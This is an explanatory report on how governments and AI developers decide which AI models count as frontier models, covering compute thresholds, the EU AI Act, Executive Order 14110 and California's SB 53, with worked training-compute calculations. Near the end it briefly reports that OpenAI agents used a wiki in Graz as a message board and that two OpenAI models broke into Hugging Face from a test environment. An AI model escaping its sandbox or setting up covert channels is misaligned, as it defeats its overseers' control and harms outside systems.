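# How governments and AI developers decide which AI models count as most capable

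## Why regulators sort AI models, and the four ways of doing it

Most AI models raise no public safety concerns. A few, at or near the highest general capability of their time, may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. People who work on AI policy call these frontier models. The European Union, South Korea, China, several US states and the US federal government have written or drafted rules that apply to only some AI models. The leading developers have adopted safety policies that work similarly. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how to identify the models it covers.

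Lawyers treat this as a question of scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, describes a rule's scope of application as what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. Sorting models helps define what is regulated. A rule on "powerful AI" with no further test would either put the same paperwork on a graduate student adapting a small language model as on OpenAI, or leave both unsure whether it applied to them. Schuett points out that the law allows neither, because EU measures may not go further than their objectives require, and courts in both the EU and the US expect people to be able to tell from a text what it requires of them.

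Other fields solve the problem with a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives the example of American banks, which count as systemically important if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The Federal Reserve supervises these banks more closely. Regulators can find a bank's assets on its balance sheet, but they have no comparable figure for how dangerous a model is.

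A rule for AI models has two parts. The trigger determines which models the rule covers, and the duties are what the developers of those models must do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurable quantity is associated with those models, at what value of that quantity the risk begins, and what to require above that value. The first four define the trigger, and the last defines the duties. Governments disagree about the trigger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. It found that all nine include the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. But it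 found that they differ on which models should be subject to those duties.

### The four ways of sorting

| Way of sorting | Who decides | On what information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Lawmakers or an agency set the number; the developer does the counting | Arithmetic operations, planned or logged | Before training, with a final count afterwards |
| Benchmark score or rank | Whoever the rule trusts to run the tests | Test results, often relative to other models | During or after training |
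| Designation by an official | A minister, agency or commission | Whatever the law allows: size, cost, test scores, number of users | Usually once the model exists, sometimes after release |
| Self-assessment | The developer | Its own tests for dangerous capabilities | During training and before release |

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. It is convenient because developers budget their computing before a training run, so they know in advance whether the rule will apply and can prepare. The figure is harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to confirm them. Heim and Koessler are more hopeful about checking, because companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a customer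 used without learning the details of the model.

Sorting by performance relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A rule can require a minimum score or compare a model with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a comparison, counting a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. Legislators don't have to update such a threshold, but it depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, last year's best is nearly as good as this year's, so very few systems qualify, however dangerous those just below the threshold may be. A model also cannot be scored until it exists, so a developer who learns from its score that the rule applies cannot go back and train it under different precautions.

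Designation means an official decides that a named model falls under a rule. This allows officials to use judgement. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission weigh factors such as the size of the training data and the number of business users. Designation also leaves developers less sure whether a rule will cover their models, because the decision can come late. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

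The developers' own policies rest on what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability thresholds, which are abilities, specified in advance, at which the company thinks it needs additional safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such policies in 2023 and 2024. The developer tests what its model can do in a given domain, which is called a capability evaluation, and then decides for itself whether the model has reached the threshold. The developer knows the model best, but it could also wrongly decide that its model falls below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let businesses decide for themselves whether it covered them, and a great many concluded that it did not.

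These ways of sorting overlap in practice. A legislature that sets a compute threshold still leaves the developer to count the compute, and an official who designates a model will probably look at its benchmark scores. Some laws add a condition on the developer's revenue or the model's number of users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that, broadly, companies set their thresholds by capability and regulators use training compute as a stand-in for it. That fairly describes how regulation began in Washington and Brussels, and compute is still the easiest criterion to explain exactly.

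### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often mistake this total for a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* wrongly described the American threshold as a number of calculations per second. A chip's speed multiplied by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

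Nobody has to log every operation to get a usable figure. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a shortcut that has become standard. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That makes 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, so another 4. The sum is 6 operations per parameter per token:

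C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading. People also differ over which parameters to include. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, while a well-known later study counted all of them. For a large model, these corrections are small compared with the tenfold gap between thresholds.

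DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters. But the model is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parameters on any one token, in this case 37 billion. Parameters that sit idle cost no arithmetic, so 37 billion is the number that belongs in the formula:

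6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using all 671 billion parameters would give roughly 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure, and wrongly put the model well over the threshold.

DeepSeek's hardware figures allow a rough check of the operation count. The company reports 2.664 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time for pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 340 trillion per second for each chip, which is slightly above the rated speed of the older A100 and plausible for the H800.

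After pre-training, developers refine a model with smaller rounds of training, and views differ on whether to count these. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, since they usually make up around 1 per cent of the total and other companies may repeat them many times on the same model. The EU's Act counts them, along with the computing used to make synthetic training data. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, including 119,000 for training it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final refinement. Together those two stages are under 5 per cent of the total, so on DeepSeek's own figures the choice makes little difference. However, those figures exclude all earlier research and trial runs, and DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason. People could reasonably disagree about how much of the teacher model's computing to count towards DeepSeek-V3's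 total.

### Proxies, over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legislators use a count of operations as a proxy for risk because it is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to mean fewer errors in prediction, which tend to mean greater capabilities, which in turn tend to mean more risk. Each link is only a tendency, so the proxy will sometimes catch models that are not dangerous (over-inclusion) or miss models that are (under-inclusion).

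Take ten invented models and number them by training compute, with model 1 using the most and model 10 the least. Suppose that models 1, 2, 4 and 8 could help someone to cause severe harm and the other six could not. Model 3 might be a video generator that needed enormous amounts of computing and has no dangerous skills. Model 8 might be a small specialist model for biology. A regulator can draw the compute line at various places:

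| Rule covers | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | None | 4 and 8 |
| Models 1 to 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Models 1 to 8 | 3, 5, 6 and 7 | None |

No line sorts all ten models correctly, because model 3, which isn't dangerous, used more compute than two of the dangerous models. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The right trade-off depends on what developers above the threshold have to do. Four unnecessary notifications to the government are a small burden if they prevent the rule from missing model 8, but the same four mistakes are a large burden if each one holds back a release for months. This is why Heim and Koessler want cruder proxies to carry lighter duties. They would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests to determine the more burdensome safeguards. *The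 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reached much the same view a year later and advised against using training compute alone.

The argument seems right, but it assumes that the filter passes dangerous models to the second stage. Model 8 gets a closer look only if the threshold is very low. Even then, a test of its skill in biology would be a better proxy for the harm somebody might do with it, but still a proxy.

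### Executive Order 14110 and the origin of the numbers

In July 2023, before any government had adopted the figure, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold above which a broadly trained model might have dangerous capabilities. It used a count of operations because the count is simple and objective, and a developer can work it out from the plan for a training run. At the prices of the time, 10^26 operations also cost around $100 million, so anyone who crossed the threshold could presumably afford to comply. The paper made no firm recommendation. It said that no broadly capable model of the day appeared dangerous enough to need such rules, so there was nothing to calibrate the number against. It also warned that better algorithms would get more capability out of the same number of operations each year, and raised the possibility of a threshold that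 falls by formula to keep up.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), contains both the real concern and a proxy for it. The concern is in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which it defines as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

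A company could hardly tell from that definition whether it had to file a report. So the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until then, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of adversarial safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release the models.

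*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the general threshold of 10^26 at roughly five times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model reaching it. Critics such as the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called the threshold arbitrary and asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who had put the same figure into a bill, answered that it was a clear way to exempt existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous abilities.

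The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and outside estimates suggest that one model had crossed it by July 2024. Specialised biology tools typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed them all. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether counting operations made sense for these tools. Data quality matters much more for such tools, and a threshold low enough to catch them also covers many small laboratories.

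The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). By then the EU had written a lower threshold of 10^25 into law, and later in 2025 California's legislators returned to 10^26.

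## The European Union: a compute presumption with room to designate

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reserves its strictest rules on models for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The provider, which is the company or other body that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The legal test for which models fall in this category is about capability, and the Act applies it through a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and through designation by the Commission.

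### General-purpose models and the 10^23 indicator

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks, but gives no way to check this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about that much compute. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The Commission raised it because the smallest of its reference models were university and non-profit research projects, which it thought unrepresentative of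 what the Act should cover.

The indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even though it generates text, because it does only one job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

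A company that uses a model only internally may still have to follow the rules. The European Commission says in its FAQ that internal use counts as putting a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there.

### High-impact capabilities

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to determine whether a model has them, but the 2025 guidelines left the choice of tools to later legislation. In the meantime, classification depends mainly on a compute threshold. If a model's training took more than 10^25 operations,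 the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission says in the guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change as models improve. If the best models of some future year took 10^27 operations to train, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 would still fall under the presumption, although it used less than a fiftieth as much compute and probably could not match them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

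The guidelines classify any model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act separately defines systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Article 52 gives this reading some support because it lets a provider argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk.

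### Notifying the Commission and counting the compute

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations, or after it learns that the model will. The two weeks will often start before training does, because the guidelines expect providers to estimate the total before a large training run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold has to keep counting, because any later training of the same model adds to the total. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider made it.

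The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines work this out for the less obvious cases, including synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates:

| Providers count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they throw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
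| Training an existing model whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model from which the new one learns by distillation |
| | Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the operations that produced all 100.

The exclusion for parent models determines how much of a teacher model's compute to count, a question raised by DeepSeek-V3. The Commission counts the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training examples, but not the compute used to train it. This is convenient for providers, who may not know how much compute went into training somebody else's model. But it also means a model can fall under the threshold even though much of its skill came from a model far above it. For example, a teacher trained with 10^26 operations might use 10^24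 operations to write examples for a smaller model, which then uses 5 × 10^24 in its own training. The smaller model's official total would be 6 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

For the estimate itself, providers can use the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token, or they can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The guidelines estimate training compute as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds they run for, H their peak speed in operations per second and U the average fraction of that speed they achieve. Their example is an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, its training compute is 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

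The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. That margin seems reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less exact in practice than the single figure in the Act implies.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong can attach its arguments to the notification, but it bears the burden of proof. To show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers, among other things, how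 far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance if its model is just above 10^25 than if it is far above.

The provider can also accept that its model has the capabilities but argue that it doesn't pose the risk. The enormous video generator with no dangerous skills mentioned earlier might leave the class this way. But the guidelines don't let a provider argue that it has made the model safe, which is probably the first argument many companies would try. In the Commission's view, safeguards reduce a risk that the model still presents, so the provider has to keep assessing that risk. This makes sense for a rule that sorts models, because otherwise a company could leave the class by promising to do what the class requires, and nobody would check that it had.

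Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the objection, so even a company with a harmless model must meet all of them in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

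### Designation and Annex XIII

The Commission can put a model in the class on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then choose whether to use its investigative powers. Under the regulation on the panel, members should be independent of every AI provider.

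In deciding whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, the Commission must take account of seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce between them:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and what counts as high-impact for each kind;
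- benchmark results and other capability evaluations, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how well it adapts to new tasks;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex sets no weights or minimum scores for its seven criteria. Reaching 10,000 business users establishes only that a model has a high impact on the market through its reach, which is one of the seven. The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act.

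A small but dangerous model will score low on the three criteria that measure the scale of training, so the case for designating it would have to rest on evaluations or the type of data it handles. The two criteria about users address a different concern. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, deals with harms such as bias, which can become systemic when a great many people use a model, even one well behind the frontier.

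A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons that arose since the designation, and again six months after any refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider.

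### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. If each of them became a provider, thousands of small firms could take on duties meant for the original developer. Under the guidelines, a company therefore becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, this time whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

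Take an invented open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is above 10^25, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. A third of its compute is 1.2 × 10^25. Now a security company trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of text about software flaws:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

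This is a fiftieth of what the rule requires, so the company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it did, the Act would presume that the modified model also had high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In the example, this lowers the amount of training that would make the modifier a provider from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion. So two companies could make the same modification, and only the one that didn't know the original figure would count as a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

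The one-third rule measures how much training somebody added, which is a poor guide to how that training changed the model. A hundred billion well-chosen tokens might make the model much better at breaking into computers. The guidelines describe the one-third threshold as only indicative, so the Commission could presumably still treat the security company as a provider. But the company would calculate that it was below the threshold, and so would have no reason to identify itself as one.

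By contrast, any training the original provider does after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, even if the provider sells the result under a new name. This prevents a company from resetting the compute count with each release. The rule also affects the deadline for new releases. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission acknowledges in its answers that a new release descended from one of them can still benefit from this delay.

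### What has happened since August 2025

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on objections since then, but for the first year it had no power to demand information from a provider, test a model or impose a fine. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment* reports that the Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months.

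Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the AI Office evidently has at least a rough idea of who they are. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

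Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests without naming any company. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A few days later a spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

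Much less is public about classification. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52* page links to the guidelines but not to any list. Cornelißen's timeline of the first six weeks of enforcement includes no designation and no ruling on an objection. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to announce notifications or its answers to objections, so it could have accepted or rejected some objections privately. Outsiders therefore have no decided case to show how far below the frontier a model must be to escape the presumption, or how close it must be for the Commission to designate it.

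### Proposals to measure capability

The Commission has looked for a better measure than compute. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on how to classify and assess general-purpose models. The studies don't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. Their subjects include training compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, reach and changes in a model's behaviour (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six, is about the legal test itself.

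Another deals with the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of inferring it from the 10^23 indicator. Its suggested procedure, Annotated Demand Levels, rates how much of each ability, such as logical reasoning, a test question requires. A model's results on questions of rising difficulty then show how much of that ability it has. The paper combines the results from different domains into a single generality score and tries the method on existing models. A regulator could set a minimum score, but it would still have to decide what that minimum should be, and a single generality score reveals little about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

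*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes measuring danger more directly, through a dual trigger that combines a capability test with safety benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes the current benchmarks as still in development. The proposal may also face a legal difficulty, because some safety benchmarks measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, and the Commission has said that safeguards are no reason to leave a model out of the class. To fit the Commission's reading of the Act, the benchmarks would have to measure what a model could do without its safeguards.

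The EU still relies on compute. The Commission said in the guidelines that it would keep looking for criteria that are reasonably easy to apply, especially for smaller companies, and that it might later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance uses capability-based risk levels, which developers define for their own models, but these levels apply to models already in the systemic-risk class.

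### Whether designation catches what the threshold misses

In practice, the safety duties apply to a model trained with less than 10^25 operations only if the European Commission designates it, and the Commission must first find out about the model. Article 52, read literally, requires a provider to notify the Commission whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute, but the Commission doesn't expect providers below the threshold to do so unless it has designated their model. This may have been the fairest approach available without official benchmarks. But the developer is usually the first to learn that a small model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, and under this approach it has no duty to tell the Commission.

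The Commission has other ways to find out. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and hand it over on request. The requests of August 2026 suggest that the AI Office is willing to ask companies it doesn't already know well. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other people's models. But the Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk, so for an open-weight model just under the threshold, the Commission may have only what the developer chose to publish.

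The regulator also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and in October 2026 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even the best-known companies can surprise the regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

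Designation should work best for a general model whose strong capabilities are publicly known. DeepSeek-V3 fell well below the compute threshold, but its developer published benchmark results comparable to those of leading closed models. The Commission could have considered designating it based on public information alone. However, DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, so the delay until August 2027 applies if the model was on the EU market by August 2025.

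Specialised models are harder to designate, and more staff alone would not solve the problem. A small biology model must first count as general-purpose, and the Commission's indicator for that covers models that produce language, images or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for including ESM3, a model that works with proteins, but acknowledges that the Act is ambiguous about biological models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not mention biology, but its explanatory recitals list biological weapons as a systemic risk and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. If the Commission reads the definition narrowly, it cannot designate such models, even though part of Annex XIII seems to be written for them.

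A small general-purpose model can also be dangerous without being equivalent to the best. Recital 111 of the Act says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and the guidelines measure "high" against the most advanced models of the day. Suppose this year's best model can help a novice make a pathogen, and in two years a much smaller model can do the same. The leading models will probably be far better by then, so the smaller model may not count as equivalent even though it poses the same danger as this year's best. The Commission could argue that the smaller model's likely impact is equivalent, which the wording of Article 51 allows, but no published decision has yet tested that reading.

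Designation will usually come after release, which also limits what the Commission can do. It can still restrict access to a model that runs on the company's own servers, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model from the market won't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

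## US states and South Korea: a compute line and a second condition

The European Commission can put a model in its strictest class even if the model falls below the compute threshold, but California gives no official that power. Its SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets two thresholds, 10^26 training operations for the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the developer. New York and Illinois have since adopted both thresholds. South Korea uses the same compute threshold, but its other conditions concern the technology and its risks, not the developer's revenue.

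### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), classes a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer (whole-number) operations count, a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

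The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the line. Later training used to make up only about 1 per cent of the total, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The statute has no rule on synthetic data or on the compute used for a teacher model, both of which the EU's guidelines cover at length.

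A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing on it. A company that takes somebody else's frontier model and trains it a little further therefore seems to fall outside the law, because it did not use 10^26 operations itself. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more to do:

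| Provision | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
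| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller companies must publish the basic facts and report incidents (the first two rows), but the Act sets no fine for those that don't (the last row).

The compute condition excludes nearly all AI models from the law, and the generality requirement excludes specialised ones such as a large video generator. The revenue condition spares start-ups and universities the heavier duties even if they train an enormous model. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid those duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that raised $3 billion last year and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties, even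 though it could afford the heavier ones and might have the most capable model in the world.

### SB 1047 and the objection about small models

California's legislators had tried a different second condition a year earlier. SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill of 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that as computing got cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models would exceed that threshold, so an amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

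At 2023 prices the two conditions were roughly equivalent. If the price of compute later fell to a tenth of that level, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $10 million and the bill would not cover it. A developer would have to use about 10^27 operations to reach $100 million. The dollar condition would have raised the compute line without any official setting a new number. It would not have corrected for better algorithms, the other reason a fixed line goes out of date.

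If SB 1047 had wrongly covered a model, its developer would have faced expensive requirements. Developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training, be able to shut the model down and undergo outside audits, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill for a July 2025 hearing. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

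Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of the bill's supporters regarded 10^26 as a rough proxy meant to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. On that view, Newsom was right that small models could be dangerous, but that was no reason to leave large ones unregulated. Legislators could write a second rule for small models if needed. The legislature stated this position in the findings of SB 53, which say that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk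 in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Newsom signed SB 53 with the same compute line that he had objected to, so it misses the same small models. It differs from the earlier bill mainly in what it requires. Developers must disclose what they do about catastrophic risk and follow their own frameworks, so a badly placed line does less harm.

### What the legislature dropped from SB 53

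An earlier draft of SB 53, which was before the Assembly committee in July 2025, dealt with small developers more directly. It let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he could not bring them under the law himself, but had to promptly send the legislature a report with a proposal for managing the risk.

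The July draft also covered more of each company's models. A developer qualified by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but its safety protocol applied to its foundation models in general, including those trained with less compute. The developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it decided which ones those were.

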